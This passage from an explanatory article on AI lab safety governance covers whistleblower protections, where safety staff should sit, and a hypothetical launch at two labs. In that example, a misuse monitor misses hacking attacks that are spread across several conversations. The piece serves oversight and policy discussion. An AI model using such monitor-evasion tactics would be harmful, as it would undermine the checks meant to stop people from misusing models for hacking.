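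European law protects more people. According to OpenAI's summary of the rules, staff may go public if the company or the authorities failed to act in time, if the public faces an imminent or manifest danger, or if reporting to the authorities would probably lead to retaliation or the hiding of evidence. The EU's whistleblower directive mainly concerns breaches of law, so it doesn't cover every reckless decision. But the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a reckless launch could break that rule. These protections probably do little for someone employed in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

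The federal bill would cover a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company broke no law. It would therefore protect far more of the people who work on AI than SB 53 does. But a general belief that the industry is moving too fast might not be specific enough.

OpenAI's policy is broader than SB 53 in one respect, because it forbids retaliation for any good-faith concern that a product could harm customers or society. But it also lists unauthorised disclosure and the use of unapproved communication channels as misconduct, so an employee who sincerely warns an outside expert over Signal could still be disciplined.

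### One safety team, or safety staff in every team?

All these arrangements depend on somebody noticing a problem, and that depends partly on where safety staff work. Those in a separate team have their own leader and budget, so a product manager can't deny them a promotion over an unwelcome test result. But they may first see a model when it is nearly finished, and colleagues may treat them as outsiders who cause delays. Safety experts described this problem to The Information when OpenAI broke up its Superalignment team in 2024.

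A safety engineer who works in a product team sees the design early and can suggest changes while they are still easy to make. Colleagues are also more likely to listen to someone who has helped them for months. But the engineer's manager wants to launch on time, and the engineer may find it hard to see faults in a model they helped build. If every product team has its own safety engineer, there may also be nobody who looks at all the risks together.

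Suppose a separate reviewer has a 35% chance of noticing a serious flaw and, after noticing it, a 90% chance of insisting on a fix. If insisting is enough to get the flaw fixed, the chance of a fix is about 32%. Suppose an engineer in the product team has a 60% chance of noticing the flaw but only a 50% chance of then insisting, which makes the chance of a fix 30%. If the engineer stays in the product team but the head of safety sets their pay, and this raises the chance of insisting to 80%, the chance of a fix rises to 48%.

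The numbers are invented, but they show why a lab should consider where people work separately from who controls their careers. NASA already separates the two to some extent for its technical specialists. But the engineer then has two bosses who want different things, and may still go easy on friends. Moving people to a new product every year or so would reduce this favoritism, though they would lose some of their detailed knowledge.

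OpenAI has tried both structures, first with the Superalignment team and later by merging safety and research. We can learn little from this about which is better, because the same leaders controlled the resources each time.

### The same launch at two labs

Suppose an engineer finds a weakness in a monitor ten days before a launch. The monitor is supposed to catch people using the model for hacking, but it misses 9 of 40 attacks when the attacker spreads the work over several conversations.

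At a lab without these arrangements, the engineer raises the concern with the product manager, who answers that the monitor passed its official test. That test used only single conversations. The head of safety recommends a delay, but the chief executive hears only that the safety team has "some remaining concerns" and keeps the date. The engineer can give up, resign or call a reporter. If nothing goes wrong, colleagues will remember the warning as a false alarm, although nobody wrote down what the engineer had predicted.

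At the other lab, the engineer files a one-page objection. The engineer estimates a 10% chance that criminals will exploit the weakness within a month, and promises to withdraw the objection if fewer than 2% of attacks succeed in a larger test. The head of safety holds the launch for up to a week. The head of product has to reply in writing, and argues that the engineer designed the 40 attacks knowing exactly how the monitor worked, while real criminals would not know this.

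That is a good point, so an outside assessor has people without this knowledge write 200 new attacks. Twelve of them, or 6%, get through. The lab launches four days late and lets only vetted customers use the model's hacking abilities until engineers fix the monitor. The board's safety committee receives the objection, the reply and the test results.

If only two attacks had got through, the lab would have lost four days and launched without restrictions. Such delays would be too much if people used the procedure over every small worry. The test also can't settle whether a 6% failure rate is acceptable, given how much the model would help defenders. The chief executive still has to decide that, but the directors can see that the remaining dispute is about values rather than the monitor.

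Even at the second lab, the engineer's manager might forbid the objection. The engineer could then report the problem anonymously, though the manager would probably guess who had reported it. If the company fired the engineer, SB 53 would protect the engineer only if they had reasonable cause to believe that the weakness posed a catastrophic danger or violated the act. A product designer who reported the same weakness would probably not have even that protection.
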